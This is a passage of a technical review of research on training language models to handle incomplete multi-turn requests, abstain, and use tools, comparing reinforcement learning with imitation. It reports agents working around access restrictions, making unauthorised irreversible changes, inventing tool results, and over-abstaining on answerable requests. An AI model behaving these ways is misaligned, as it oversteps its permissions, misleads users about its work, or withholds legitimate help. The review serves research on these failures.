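Training began with complete problems in one message, to establish a typical reward for the model. It then moved to conversations with two shards and added another shard each time the average reward reached 80% of that level, up to five. After that, conversation lengths were random. A small Qwen3 model trained with this curriculum kept 71.9% of its single-message accuracy, compared with 63.2% when trained without it.

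*RLSTA* targets the influence of old responses instead of trying to prevent early answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, asked GPT-4o to classify wrong final answers, and it attributed at least 70% of them to earlier responses. The sample included only problems that the models usually solved when they had all the information at once, so other causes were bound to be uncommon. For training, the researchers chose conversations in which a model did worse than it would with a single message. They then trained only its last response, $m$, with the reward

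$$R = R_v + \frac{1}{G} \left( \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{\text{ref}}(m_t \mid i^{\text{full}}, m_1, \dots, m_{t-1}) \right)^{1/n}$$

where $R_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the response. The second term is the anchor. It takes the probability that the starting model would have given to each token if it had read the complete request, $i^{\text{full}}$, in one message, and averages these probabilities geometrically. A response about Andrew's imaginary croissant should get a small anchor reward, because the complete request never mentions one. The anchor can add at most $1/G$, so as long as at least one attempt in the group is wrong, no correct answer earns less than the group's average.

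*ICPO* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to notice whether a request is complete. A stronger model first removed one or two conditions from some mathematics problems. On complete problems, the model being trained earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer. On incomplete ones, it earned 1 if it asked one or more questions, discussed the problem without solving it, gave conditional answers, or refused, and 0 if it answered outright. The reward did not depend on whether the model asked about the missing condition, so a refusal earned as much as a useful question.

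### Gains, transfer and losses

All three projects trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through general post-training. The table gives its accuracy before and after.

| | RLAAR | RLSTA | ICPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sharded mathematics and programming problems | Sharded mathematics problems | Mathematics problems in one message, some incomplete |
| Mathematics over several turns | 59.8% → 79.2% | 63.8% → 85.7% | 35.4% → 55.4% |
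| Other tasks over several turns | Database queries 38.5% → 65.4%, tool calls 35.0% → 49.3% | Python 31.2% → 35.0% | None tested |
| Tasks in one message | Mathematics 82.2% → 83.4%, tool calls 95.8% → 92.8% | Summaries 59.4% → 59.0% | Competition mathematics 27.7% → 38.2% |

Each method added about 20 points on mathematics. However, the same starting model scored from 35.4% to 63.8% depending on the test, so the tests differed in difficulty or scoring and the final scores can't show which method is best.

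Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared RLSTA with Li's published results for RLAAR on this model, measuring the share of its single-message accuracy that the model kept over several turns. The averages were close, at 74.4% for RLSTA and 76.4% for RLAAR. RLSTA did better on tool calls (69% against 53%), and RLAAR did better on database queries (87% against 69%).

Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the special rewards. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues used only the correctness reward on sharded mathematics, accuracy rose by 7 to 17 points in four models. The anchor added another 4 to 8 points. It also helped Qwen2.5-3B transfer to Python, where the model's score fell from 22.0% to 19.0% with the correctness reward alone but rose to 25.6% with the anchor. In the ICPO experiment, 12 of the 20 points came from ordinary reinforcement learning on complete problems.

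Only RLSTA's tests included users who state a wrong fact and later correct it. Abstaining can't help with this, since the first request appears complete. RLSTA raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these conversations from 66.9% to 82.2%, but the correctness reward alone raised it to 83.6%, so practice seems to matter more than the anchor for this problem.

Transfer outside mathematics was uneven. RLAAR's training included no database queries or tool calls, so its gains on those tasks are transfer, but they varied by model. In the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on tool calls over several turns rose only from 40.2% to 41.3%. RLSTA raised accuracy on Python by 18 points in Qwen3-4B and by 4 to 7 points in the other three models.

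The losses on single-message tasks were mostly small. Qwen2.5-7B lost three points on tool calls with RLAAR. Llama 3.1 8B lost about three points on mathematics with RLSTA, while its accuracy over several turns rose by 21 points.

### Learning to wait too long

A model can also learn to abstain when it has everything it needs. Li varied the share of training conversations with missing shards and measured the effect on Qwen3-1.7B:

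| Conversations with missing shards | Share of single-message accuracy kept | Abstention when shards are missing |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

At 50%, the model almost always abstained when it should have, but it also abstained on so many answerable requests that it did far worse than before training. Abstaining is easy to learn because the model gets the reward for outputting one fixed word, whereas solving a problem takes skill.

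Other work shows that training a model to abstain can also make it decline answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that could consult retrieved documents, including a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned to abstain. That model abstained on 89.7% of unanswerable questions, up from 57.0% for its starting model, but it attempted only 42.7% of answerable ones, and its accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5%. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), however, reinforcement learning that rewarded both abstention and a correct explanation of what was missing preserved performance on answerable questions.

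In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) corrected the same problem with a second stage of training. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to wait or ask, but the models then tended to wait too long. In the second stage, the original model read the complete request in one message while the trained copy read it as a conversation. Training then moved the copy's token probabilities for the final answer towards the original's. Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92–100% of their original single-message accuracy on sharded mathematics. The method also recovered most of the loss on database queries and tool calls, but only after a little more training on those tasks.

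These results are good evidence that the networks can handle requests that arrive in pieces. Both this method and RLSTA use the model's own single-message behaviour as the standard, so they extend an existing ability to a new setting. They can't teach a model to solve a problem it would fail even when given all the details at once.

### Does ordinary reinforcement learning make the failure worse?

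Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards makes models more likely to get lost in conversation. If every training problem is complete, the model is sometimes rewarded for answering confidently but never for asking a question. It will therefore probably learn to answer every request, even requests that lack a necessary detail.

In several experiments, reinforcement learning made models more likely to answer incomplete or unanswerable requests. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues' models gave more direct answers and asked fewer questions when a conversation began with an incomplete request. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that such training could reduce refusals of unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Replacing 10% of the training data with unanswerable problems largely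 restored the refusals. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also found that abstention got worse during this stage of post-training. In Li's table, abstention fell from 23.0% to 17.4% when no training conversation had missing shards.

But in the ICPO experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy over several turns from 17.0% to 26.1% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 35.4% to 47.2% in one with 7 billion. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models getting better at mathematics. They don't report single-message accuracy on the same problems, so the gap between single-message and multi-turn accuracy might still have widened. In Li's experiment the gap narrowed, although that training used conversations rather than single messages.

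The paper also overstates ICPO's advantage. It reports an average improvement of about 75% over ordinary reinforcement learning, but its own scores give that figure only relative to the starting models. The average improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning is about 22% (from 26.1% to 32.8% and from 47.2% to 55.4%).

Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to make models answer incomplete requests more readily, but these experiments don't show that it makes their final answers worse. The effect on behaviour also depends on the reward. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a reward favouring efficient reasoning has the opposite effect. For an agent, though, the actions it takes along the way may matter more than its final answer. A chatbot that guesses too early can correct itself in the next message, but an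 agent may not be able to undo a mistake such as booking the wrong flight.

### Agents with tools

The sharded tool-call task only tests whether a model writes the right calls. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests agents that call tools and use the results. Its benchmark has 2,620 problems, each with an incomplete first request and two follow-ups. In one problem, the user asks when an upcoming big game takes place. The agent can choose from 48 tool functions, but must first find out that the user means a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game in October. One language model plays the user, and another judges whether the agent fully met each request.

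The best of nine models, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 69.6% of requests but completed all three requests in 39.8% of conversations. The nine did not include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the strongest current agents may do better.

If the three requests in a conversation were independent and each succeeded 69.6% of the time, the agent would complete $0.696^3 \approx 34\%$ of conversations. All nine models have completion rates about 6 to 8 percentage points higher than this kind of calculation predicts. Successes therefore tend to occur in the same conversations, either because some problems are easier or because an agent that finds the right tool early can keep using it. The low completion rate is not evidence that one failure makes the next more likely.

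Compounding leaves out changes in the success rate during a conversation. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 74.7% of first requests, 65.4% of second ones and 68.6% of third ones, and every other model also did best on the first. If requests were independent, the completion rate would be about 42% had Opus kept its initial rate throughout, compared with 34% at its three actual rates. The decline on later requests could therefore lower the completion rate by about as much as the clustering of successes raises it.

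Some of this decline may come from the scoring. The judge is given only the tool results for the current request, so it may reject a correct answer that relies on an earlier result. Its decisions agreed substantially with human annotators' overall, but Gholami and colleagues have not measured how much the missing context affects scores on follow-ups. They also didn't test a version in which the user gives every detail at once, so the benchmark can't show how many failures come from missing details. Every agent did best on the first request, which is the one that deliberately leaves details out.

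## Calling a tool when the right move is to stop

An agent may have no tool that can do the job, even when the request is complete. It should then say so, but some agents invent a tool, use an irrelevant one, or work around the obstacle. Training can make this worse. In one experiment, reinforcement learning made a small model better at using tools but raised the rate at which it hallucinated missing tools from 35% to 90%. Much stronger models have related problems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for example to reach data that required a token or a fee.

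*From Evidence to Action* (2026) calls the right behaviour "investigated non-action", meaning that the agent finds out why it should not act, then stops without changing anything. By this standard, an agent that refuses immediately is also wrong, because it hasn't established that there is a reason to refuse.

### Skipped calls, ignored results and invented output

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 released models with the same prompts, tool descriptions and settings. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. A tool is required in 750 of them, and the other 250 are controls, which offer the same tools but don't require one. The tools are mock-ups that return values a model would not expect, such as a share price that differs from the one it probably remembers, so an answer from memory will be wrong.

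In each task, the model first decides whether to call a tool, and the software supplies the result of any valid call. The model then writes its answer and can make no further calls. Soni counts a call as skipped if the model made no valid call, a result as ignored if the answer doesn't use it, and output as fabricated if the answer adds invented details, such as a filing date that the tool never returned. A rule-based program and two language models label each response, and the majority decides. The table gives percentages for seven of the models.

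| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Fabricated output | Called a tool on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
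| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Skipping the tool was the most common failure in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, which more often called the tool and then ignored the result. The labels are uncertain by a few percentage points. On average, models used tools correctly on 75.0% of tasks by majority vote, but on 71.1% by the rule-based program alone, which can reject a correct paraphrase.

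The two Llama models also called tools on most tasks that needed none. Soni calls this the "Always-Call" pattern, but the name doesn't quite fit, since Llama 3.1 70B made a valid call on about 76% of the tasks that required one and 78% of those that didn't. Its calls had almost nothing to do with whether a tool was needed. Qwen2.5-72B is about the same size and made no unnecessary calls, so size can't explain the difference. We can't identify the cause from this benchmark because these are released models that differ in many other ways.

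Some skipped calls can mislead the user. Two small models that Soni left out of the ranking made no valid calls on tasks that required one, though for one of them the software that reads tool calls may have been part of the reason. Some of their answers still cited a tool by name and gave a plausible value, so a user would think the agent had looked it up.

The tools in ToolFailBench always work, but real ones sometimes return an error or nothing. An agent may then report a value that the tool never returned. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) audits nine production frameworks for building agents and finds that none of their built-in prompts include instructions for handling a failed call or useless output.

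### Missing and irrelevant tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when the tool they need isn't available. They chose 296 tools and wrote two requests for each. In the missing-tool test, the user asks for a tool by name but the prompt provides none. Given one such request, Qwen2.5-7B claimed to have used "get_restaurant_address" and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In the distractor test, the user describes a task and the prompt offers one tool that can't do it, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

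The right response is to say that the necessary tool is unavailable. DeepSeek-R1 graded the responses and counted any direct answer as a hallucination, because the requests are for information that a model can't get without the tool.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that require tools. The model had to reason before calling a tool. Its reward on held-out tasks rose steadily during training, and so did both hallucination rates. The table also includes a version trained without reasoning and two attempted remedies.

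| Model | Hallucinated with a missing tool | Hallucinated with a distractor | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| RL with reasoning, plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| RL with reasoning, then preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

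Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. After RL with reasoning, the model's score on a test of following basic instructions fell only from 62.4% to 59.8%, and its score on a test of multi-turn tool calls rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

To test whether overfitting to tasks with tools explained the rise in hallucinations, Yin and colleagues trained the model instead on GSM8K's math problems, which involve no tools. Both hallucination rates still rose as training progressed.

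### Is reasoning to blame?

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is tied to reasoning more than to reinforcement learning in general. Their main evidence is that a version trained without reasoning, on the same data and with the same reward and settings, hallucinated only slightly more than before. But that version also learned much less: its reward rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the version that reasoned. A fairer comparison would use an earlier checkpoint of the reasoning version, when the two rewards matched at about 0.28.

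Comparisons between existing models give some support to their conclusion. In all eight pairs they tested, the version that reasoned more hallucinated more on both tests. The gap was sometimes small. For example, Kimi K2 hallucinated a missing tool in 1.0% of cases and its reasoning version in 4.4%. Qwen3-8B is the cleanest comparison because its reasoning mode uses the same weights. Turning on reasoning raised its missing-tool rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more responses out of 296, and its distractor rate from 36.2% to 56.8%.

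The training tasks may matter at least as much. Every SynTool task came with the tools it required and every GSM8K problem had an answer, so neither kind of training rewarded the model for declining. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, adding a small share of unanswerable problems largely restored the refusals that similar training had removed. Yin and colleagues did not try adding tasks with missing tools to the reinforcement learning. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model that reasons may learn more thoroughly that there is always a tool to call.

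Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the network by comparing its activations before and after the GSM8K training. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in some layers for tool requests. This evidence is too weak to show that the drop is the mechanism behind the hallucinations, although *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a later discussion of the result, presents it that way. After the SynTool training, similarity fell by about the same amount for tool tasks and mathematics problems, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have a full causal account.

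### Does restraint have to cost ability?

Warning the trained model in the prompt not to use any tools that weren't explicitly provided made almost no difference. The researchers also did preference training, using DPO on pairs of responses. When the tool was missing, the preferred response said so and the rejected one invented a result. When the tool was available, the preferred response called it and the rejected one refused.

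DPO removed about 62% of the increase in missing-tool hallucinations, but also about 48% of the gain in reward. Yin and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off and say that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but testing one method on one model can't show that the loss is unavoidable. After DPO, the model was still better at tool tasks than the starting model, and a different mix of preference pairs or a different kind of training might have preserved more of the gain.

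Some reinforcement learning has reduced unnecessary tool calls while improving performance. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) included attempts without tools in each group that GRPO compares, and penalised redundant calls mainly on easier questions. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method reduced tool calls by 18–25% and raised average performance by 7–10%. However, learning to skip unnecessary tools is a slightly different problem from learning to admit that a necessary tool is missing.

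*ASTRA* (2026) is closer to the missing-tool problem. Its developers added irrelevant tools to every reinforcement learning task, some of them similar to the right ones. If a task has $n$ parts and the agent solves $\hat{n}$ of them with $c$ calls, the reward is approximately

$$\frac{2\hat{n}}{n + c}$$

An agent that solves all four parts of a task with four calls earns 1, and one that needs eight calls earns about 0.67. The training raised Qwen3-32B's score from 47.5% to 65.5% on benchmark tasks with a missing function, and from 59.0% to 76.5% on the ordinary version. The developers also used supervised fine-tuning, so these gains don't show how much the irrelevant tools helped. The scores measure task success, not how often the model invented a call.

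A more direct approach is to reward the agent for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) changes this for agents that search for information. Its abstention reward depends on the question, whereas the dialogue experiments used a fixed one. Abstaining earns roughly $1 - p$, where $p$ is the estimated chance that the model would answer correctly, minus a penalty that varies during training. Ignoring the penalty, a model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.8 by abstaining and an average of 0.2 by answering. With an 80% chance, these figures are reversed.

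*Bench2Robust* (2026) trains agents on tasks they can't complete, but its reward has no positive term for stopping correctly, so the developers don't claim that the reward taught the agents to abstain.

Rewarding abstention too generously would encourage agents to give up early, which they already do in some settings. In *MANTRA* (2026), a test of whether agents follow written procedures, most failures were skipped steps. Agents often changed something without first running the checks the manual required. In three of the domains, the most common forbidden call was a transfer to a human when the agent should have handled the request itself.

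### A controller that decides when to step in

Another approach leaves the agent's weights unchanged and adds a small model to guide it. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built a controller called SURE-Act, which chooses among four kinds of action: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change, and making an irreversible one. The agent then writes the message or tool call.

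To train the controller, they needed to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They saved 1,036 decision points from ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for tool use over many turns. At each one they copied the environment, forced the agent to take each allowed kind of action for one turn, and let it finish the task normally. This produced 3,115 outcomes, each with a score of

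$$y = s - c - r$$

where $s$ measures success, $c$ is the cost of the interaction, and $r$ is 1 if the agent made an irreversible change without the required authorisation. The controller, based on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, learned to predict all three. An additional loss trained it to rank the options. If action $a$ scored higher than action $b$ by $g$, the loss was

$$\max\big(0,\ g - (\hat{Q}_a - \hat{Q}_b)\big)$$

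where $\hat{Q}$ is the predicted score. The loss is zero only if the controller prefers $a$ by at least the observed gap.

When the controller chose every action, it overrode the agent at 93% of decisions and lowered the benchmark score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.071. Liu and colleagues therefore added a stopping rule. If the controller proposes the same kind of action three times in a row, the agent takes over for the rest of the task. With this rule, overrides fell to 23% of decisions, and the score rose to 0.034 above the unmodified agent's.

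On 89 new families of tasks, SURE-Act's gains were 0.058 for Qwen3-4B, 0.022 for Qwen3-8B and 0.025 for Qwen3-14B. For the two smaller models, the confidence intervals that account for variation between task families include zero. SURE-Act also beat rules adapted from two earlier systems, SAGE-Agent and Calibrate-Then-Act, by 0.151 and 0.144, but these are weak baselines. Both rules intervened at every decision, and they must have made the agent worse than leaving it alone, because the margins are much larger than SURE-Act's own gain.

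The gains may come mostly from intervening rarely rather than from choosing actions well. Handing over after two identical proposals instead of three raised the gain on new tasks from 0.023 to 0.036, while waiting for five led to a small loss. Liu and colleagues also tried a fixed schedule of actions that intervened about as often as the controller, and could not show that the learned choices did better.

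The controller didn't learn when to ask for help, choosing to ask the user at only 0.36% of decisions. In 24 pairs of tasks, the researchers moved a missing fact between the environment, where the agent could look it up, and the user, who had to supply it. The controller preferred looking it up in both versions of every pair. Unauthorised irreversible changes became more common in every evaluation that reported them, so Liu and colleagues describe the result as a gain in competence, not safety.

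The training data may have been too noisy to teach this. When the researchers repeated the labelling, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

A version for customer service had the opposite problem. It could also hand the conversation to a human, and it did so at all 6,771 decisions in the test. Liu and colleagues traced this to the training labels. To save time, they had cut off each trial after a fixed number of turns, but the benchmark scores any conversation that doesn't end naturally as zero. Handing over ends the conversation immediately, so it was the only action that could score above zero.

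## Imitation and reinforcement learning from the same starting point

Some of the fixes so far used imitation and others used reinforcement learning (RL), but mostly with different models and data, so we can't tell from their results which kind of training works better or why. Two experiments from 2026 controlled the training more tightly. In the first, one model learned from the same 200 questions by either imitation or RL. The RL version solved more of the hardest questions than the imitation version, but the evidence that it gained a new ability is weak. The second experiment also controlled what the model learned in pretraining. It shows that a model that fails at a task almost every time can start to succeed at it after RL on easier tasks.

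### Counting attempts and turns

In the first experiment, from *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues measure success with Pass@(k,T), a version of pass@k in which each of the $k$ attempts can use at most $T$ rounds of interaction. The pass@k formula still applies, but it counts only successes within the limit $T$. Suppose an agent is allowed two searches per attempt and succeeds in two of eight attempts at a question. Then Pass@(4,2) is $1 - \binom{6}{4}/\binom{8}{4} = 1 - 15/70 \approx 0.79$. If all eight attempts fail when only one search is allowed, Pass@(4,1) is 0.

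The turn limit matters because an agent sometimes needs the result of one search to write the next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it may have to look up the film to get the director's name, then look up the director. With one search per attempt, it can't use the name it finds. More attempts don't help unless the agent already knows or guesses who the director is, because each attempt starts without the results of earlier ones.

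A larger turn budget can lower an agent's score, since the agent may keep searching when it should answer. On one type of question, Zhai and colleagues found that the starting model succeeded in 31.6% of single attempts with up to two searches, but in only 18.6% with up to five. This result contradicts their proof that Pass@(k,T) can't fall as $T$ rises, which assumes that the agent can ignore the extra turns and behaves the same way under both limits.

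### Two hundred questions, two kinds of training

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as in the experiments on incomplete requests. The questions came from HotPotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on two paragraphs. For each question, the agent could search ten paragraphs, eight of them irrelevant, and each search returned the paragraph that best matched its keywords. Half of the 200 training questions asked for a comparison, such as which of two people is older, so the agent could write both searches from the question alone. The other half were bridge questions, like the one about the director, where the second search depends on the result of the first.

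For imitation, the experimenters fine-tuned the model on one expert trajectory per question. For RL, they used GRPO with groups of eight attempts and a reward of 1 if the answer matched the correct one. The test had 100 new questions of each type, plus 100 mathematics problems without tools. Each version of the model made 64 attempts at every question, with up to five searches per attempt on the non-mathematics questions. The table shows how many questions each version answered correctly at least once.

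| Questions solved, out of 100 | Starting model | After SFT | After RL | Gained and lost with SFT | Gained and lost with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison (independent searches) | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 and 2 | 5 and 1 |
| Bridge (dependent searches) | 77 | 73 | 81 | 3 and 7 | 5 and 1 |
| Mathematics (no searches) | 84 | 89 | 84 | 5 and 0 | 3 and 3 |

Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of questions it can solve at least once. They conclude that RL expands the boundary when searches depend on each other, and that imitation shrinks it.

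The ranking is different when each model gets only one attempt per question. On bridge questions, the starting model did best, succeeding 36.3% of the time, followed by the RL version at 33.5% and the SFT version at 27.4%. On comparison questions, the SFT version did best at 39.8%, followed by the RL version at 27.8% and the starting model at 18.6%. Surprisingly, RL did not improve single-attempt success on bridge questions, even though it rewards single attempts for succeeding.

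### Did reinforcement learning create a new ability?

On bridge questions, the RL version solved five that the starting model never solved and lost one. If the two were equally good, each of these six questions would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as five to one, in either direction, is

$$2 \times \frac{\binom{6}{5} + \binom{6}{6}}{2^6} = \frac{14}{64} \approx 0.22$$

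A difference this large would therefore be common by chance. SFT gained five mathematics problems and lost none, for which the probability is about 0.06 by the same test. That is stronger evidence, but few people would conclude from it that 200 examples of searching had taught the model mathematics.

The comparison between RL and SFT is more convincing. Of the ten bridge questions that only one of these two versions could solve, the RL version could solve nine. A split this uneven would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.02. However, this is the most uneven of nine possible comparisons between the three models, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. Each version also comes from a single training run. After 850 of its 1,000 training steps, the RL version solved 78 bridge questions, just one more than the starting model.

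A model may still be able to solve a question that it failed in all 64 attempts. Those failures are reasonably compatible with a success rate $p$ as high as about 4.6%, the solution to $(1-p)^{64} = 0.05$. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time would fail all 64 attempts about 27% of the time. Zhai and colleagues check their counts by simulating new attempts at the observed success rates, but a question with no observed successes will never be solved in these simulations, so they can't show whether its true rate is zero. Their formal definition makes the problem worse by allowing unlimited attempts. A language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so nearly every question would fall inside its boundary before any training.

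The results at other turn limits also count against the idea that RL taught the agent to chain searches:

| Searches allowed | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 72 | 80 |
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Each figure is the number of bridge questions solved at least once in 64 attempts. The starting model solved 67 with a single search, so most of the questions did not need two dependent searches. With only ten paragraphs to choose from, a query based on the question's wording can sometimes find the second paragraph directly. The RL agent's lead over the starting model is four questions both with one search and with five. If RL had taught the agent to chain searches, that lead should be small with one search and grow with more.

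Counting a question as solved after one success in 64 attempts also gives credit for guessing. Without searching, the SFT version got 67 of the 100 comparison questions right at least once, probably because many of them have only two plausible answers.

Whether RL adds abilities is still an open question. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, holds that RL leaves the original model's limits largely in place. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* uses the same metric on other tasks and finds gains that depend on the turn budget.

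### Is the learning signal the only difference?

Zhai and colleagues attribute the nine-to-one split to the learning signal, because both versions trained on the same 200 questions. But the training differed in several other ways.

The expert trajectories came from a template that the experimenters filled in using HotPotQA's notes on which paragraphs contain the answer. In every example, the agent searches for the exact title of one correct paragraph, then the other, and answers. No search returns the wrong paragraph, so the SFT model never saw what to do when one does. The RL version made about 16,000 attempts of its own, with varied wording and many mistakes. Its training took about 55 hours on one GPU, while SFT took 12 minutes. This RL setup beat this SFT setup on bridge questions, but the experiment can't show whether the advantage came from the reward, the source of the trajectories,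 or their number.

The number of examples can matter a lot when comparing SFT with RL. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 tasks that require other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse than RL, but SFT on as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, came close to RL's score. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match the total number of RL attempts, raised SFT's score to the same level as RL's, perhaps because incorrect solutions still contain many correct steps.

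The source of the examples also mattered, because solutions from the RL-trained model were better training data than solutions from a larger model. A mix of 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger one gave a better result than RL itself, though Hou and colleagues still had to run RL first to get most of this data. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) similarly reports that SFT on attempts from an RL run nearly matched RL and caused only slightly more forgetting. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) keeps the usual SFT objective but first uses sampling to bring expert examples closer to what the model would write itself.

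Direct comparisons on tool use don't consistently favour either method. The largest, *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026), used six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three datasets of tool calls. SFT did best in 15 of 18 cases when models were trained and tested on the same dataset. When they were tested on a different dataset, GRPO did best in 29 of 54 cases and SFT in 19, but the average difference was less than one point. GRPO also used far more computation per example.

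RL tends to do better than SFT on tasks that take an agent many turns. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) starts from a model that had already been through RL. Further RL raised its accuracy on multi-turn tool calls from 54.1% to 59.5%, while SFT lowered it to 53.3%. SFT was slightly ahead on the two other benchmarks. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), SFT lowered three of four models' scores on a multi-turn benchmark by 5 to 14 points, and RL on the same data did better.

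The ranking can reverse depending on what the reward measures. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) compares the two methods on chemistry questions that require tools, and the pass rate was 5.5 to 8.5 points higher with SFT alone than with RL alone. The reward checked only the tool calls, not the final answer, so RL gave the model no feedback on how to report a result. The SFT examples ended with complete answers that the model could copy.

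### What the training changed

Zhai and colleagues looked for the source of RL's gain in three ways. They first measured the starting model's perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, on the RL version's successful trajectories. Perplexity was 2.07 for search queries and 3.08 for reasoning and answers, so they conclude that RL mainly changed how the agent uses what it finds.

But reasoning may be harder to predict than a query that copies a name from the question. The SFT version's trajectories had perplexities of 2.73 and 3.93, almost the same ratio. The gap therefore probably reflects the type of text rather than anything specific to RL.

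The second measure was variety. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the starting model used 40 different sequences of searches on average, the RL version 46 and the SFT version 15. This is the clearest of the three results, and it may explain why SFT did badly when the agent had many attempts, since an agent that repeats the same few searches gains little from more attempts. SFT may have reduced variety more than ability, in which case sampling at a higher temperature might let the model answer some of the lost questions. Zhai and colleagues tested only one temperature and list this as an important gap.

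For the third measure, they gave the searches from one version's successful attempts to another version and asked it to answer. With the starting model's searches, the starting model got 10 of 77 questions right and the RL version got 11. With the RL version's searches, each got 12 of 81 right. These differences are far too small to show whether the gain came from better searching or better answering. All the searches came from attempts that had led to a correct answer, yet over 85% of the new answers were wrong, so the changed prompt must have made the task much harder or made the answers less likely to match the reference answers exactly.

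Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL shifts the agent towards strategies it already had and adds few new ones. That may well be right, but it fits poorly with their claim that RL teaches new capabilities. If the starting model already used the successful strategies occasionally, RL made rare successes more common.

### On-policy distillation

A third method combines features of the other two. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) makes its own attempts, as in RL. But instead of one reward at the end, a stronger model (the teacher) gives feedback on every token. Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the student gives to token $v$ after the text it has written so far, and let $q_t(v)$ be the teacher's probability after the same text. Training minimises

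$$\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v) \log \frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

over the student's attempts. The inner sum is zero when student and teacher agree completely, and large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely.

This can separate two choices that ordinary comparisons of SFT and RL mix together: who writes the training text and how the student learns from it. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested all four combinations on mathematics with a 0.6-billion-parameter student. With the same objective, training on text written by the student instead of the teacher raised average accuracy by 1.8 points and pass@k by 2.1.

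The objective above gives most weight to tokens the student favours, while the alternative, which is closer to SFT, gives most weight to tokens the teacher favours. Training with the objective above raised accuracy by 2.5 points on average but did not consistently improve pass@k, because the student's answers became less varied.

That loss of variety affected later training. In one comparison, the student trained with the first objective scored higher on a mathematics benchmark before RL but was the worse starting point for it. Its score fell from about 45% to 36% during RL, while the score of the student trained with the second objective rose from about 40% to 45%.

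### Controlling what the model learned first

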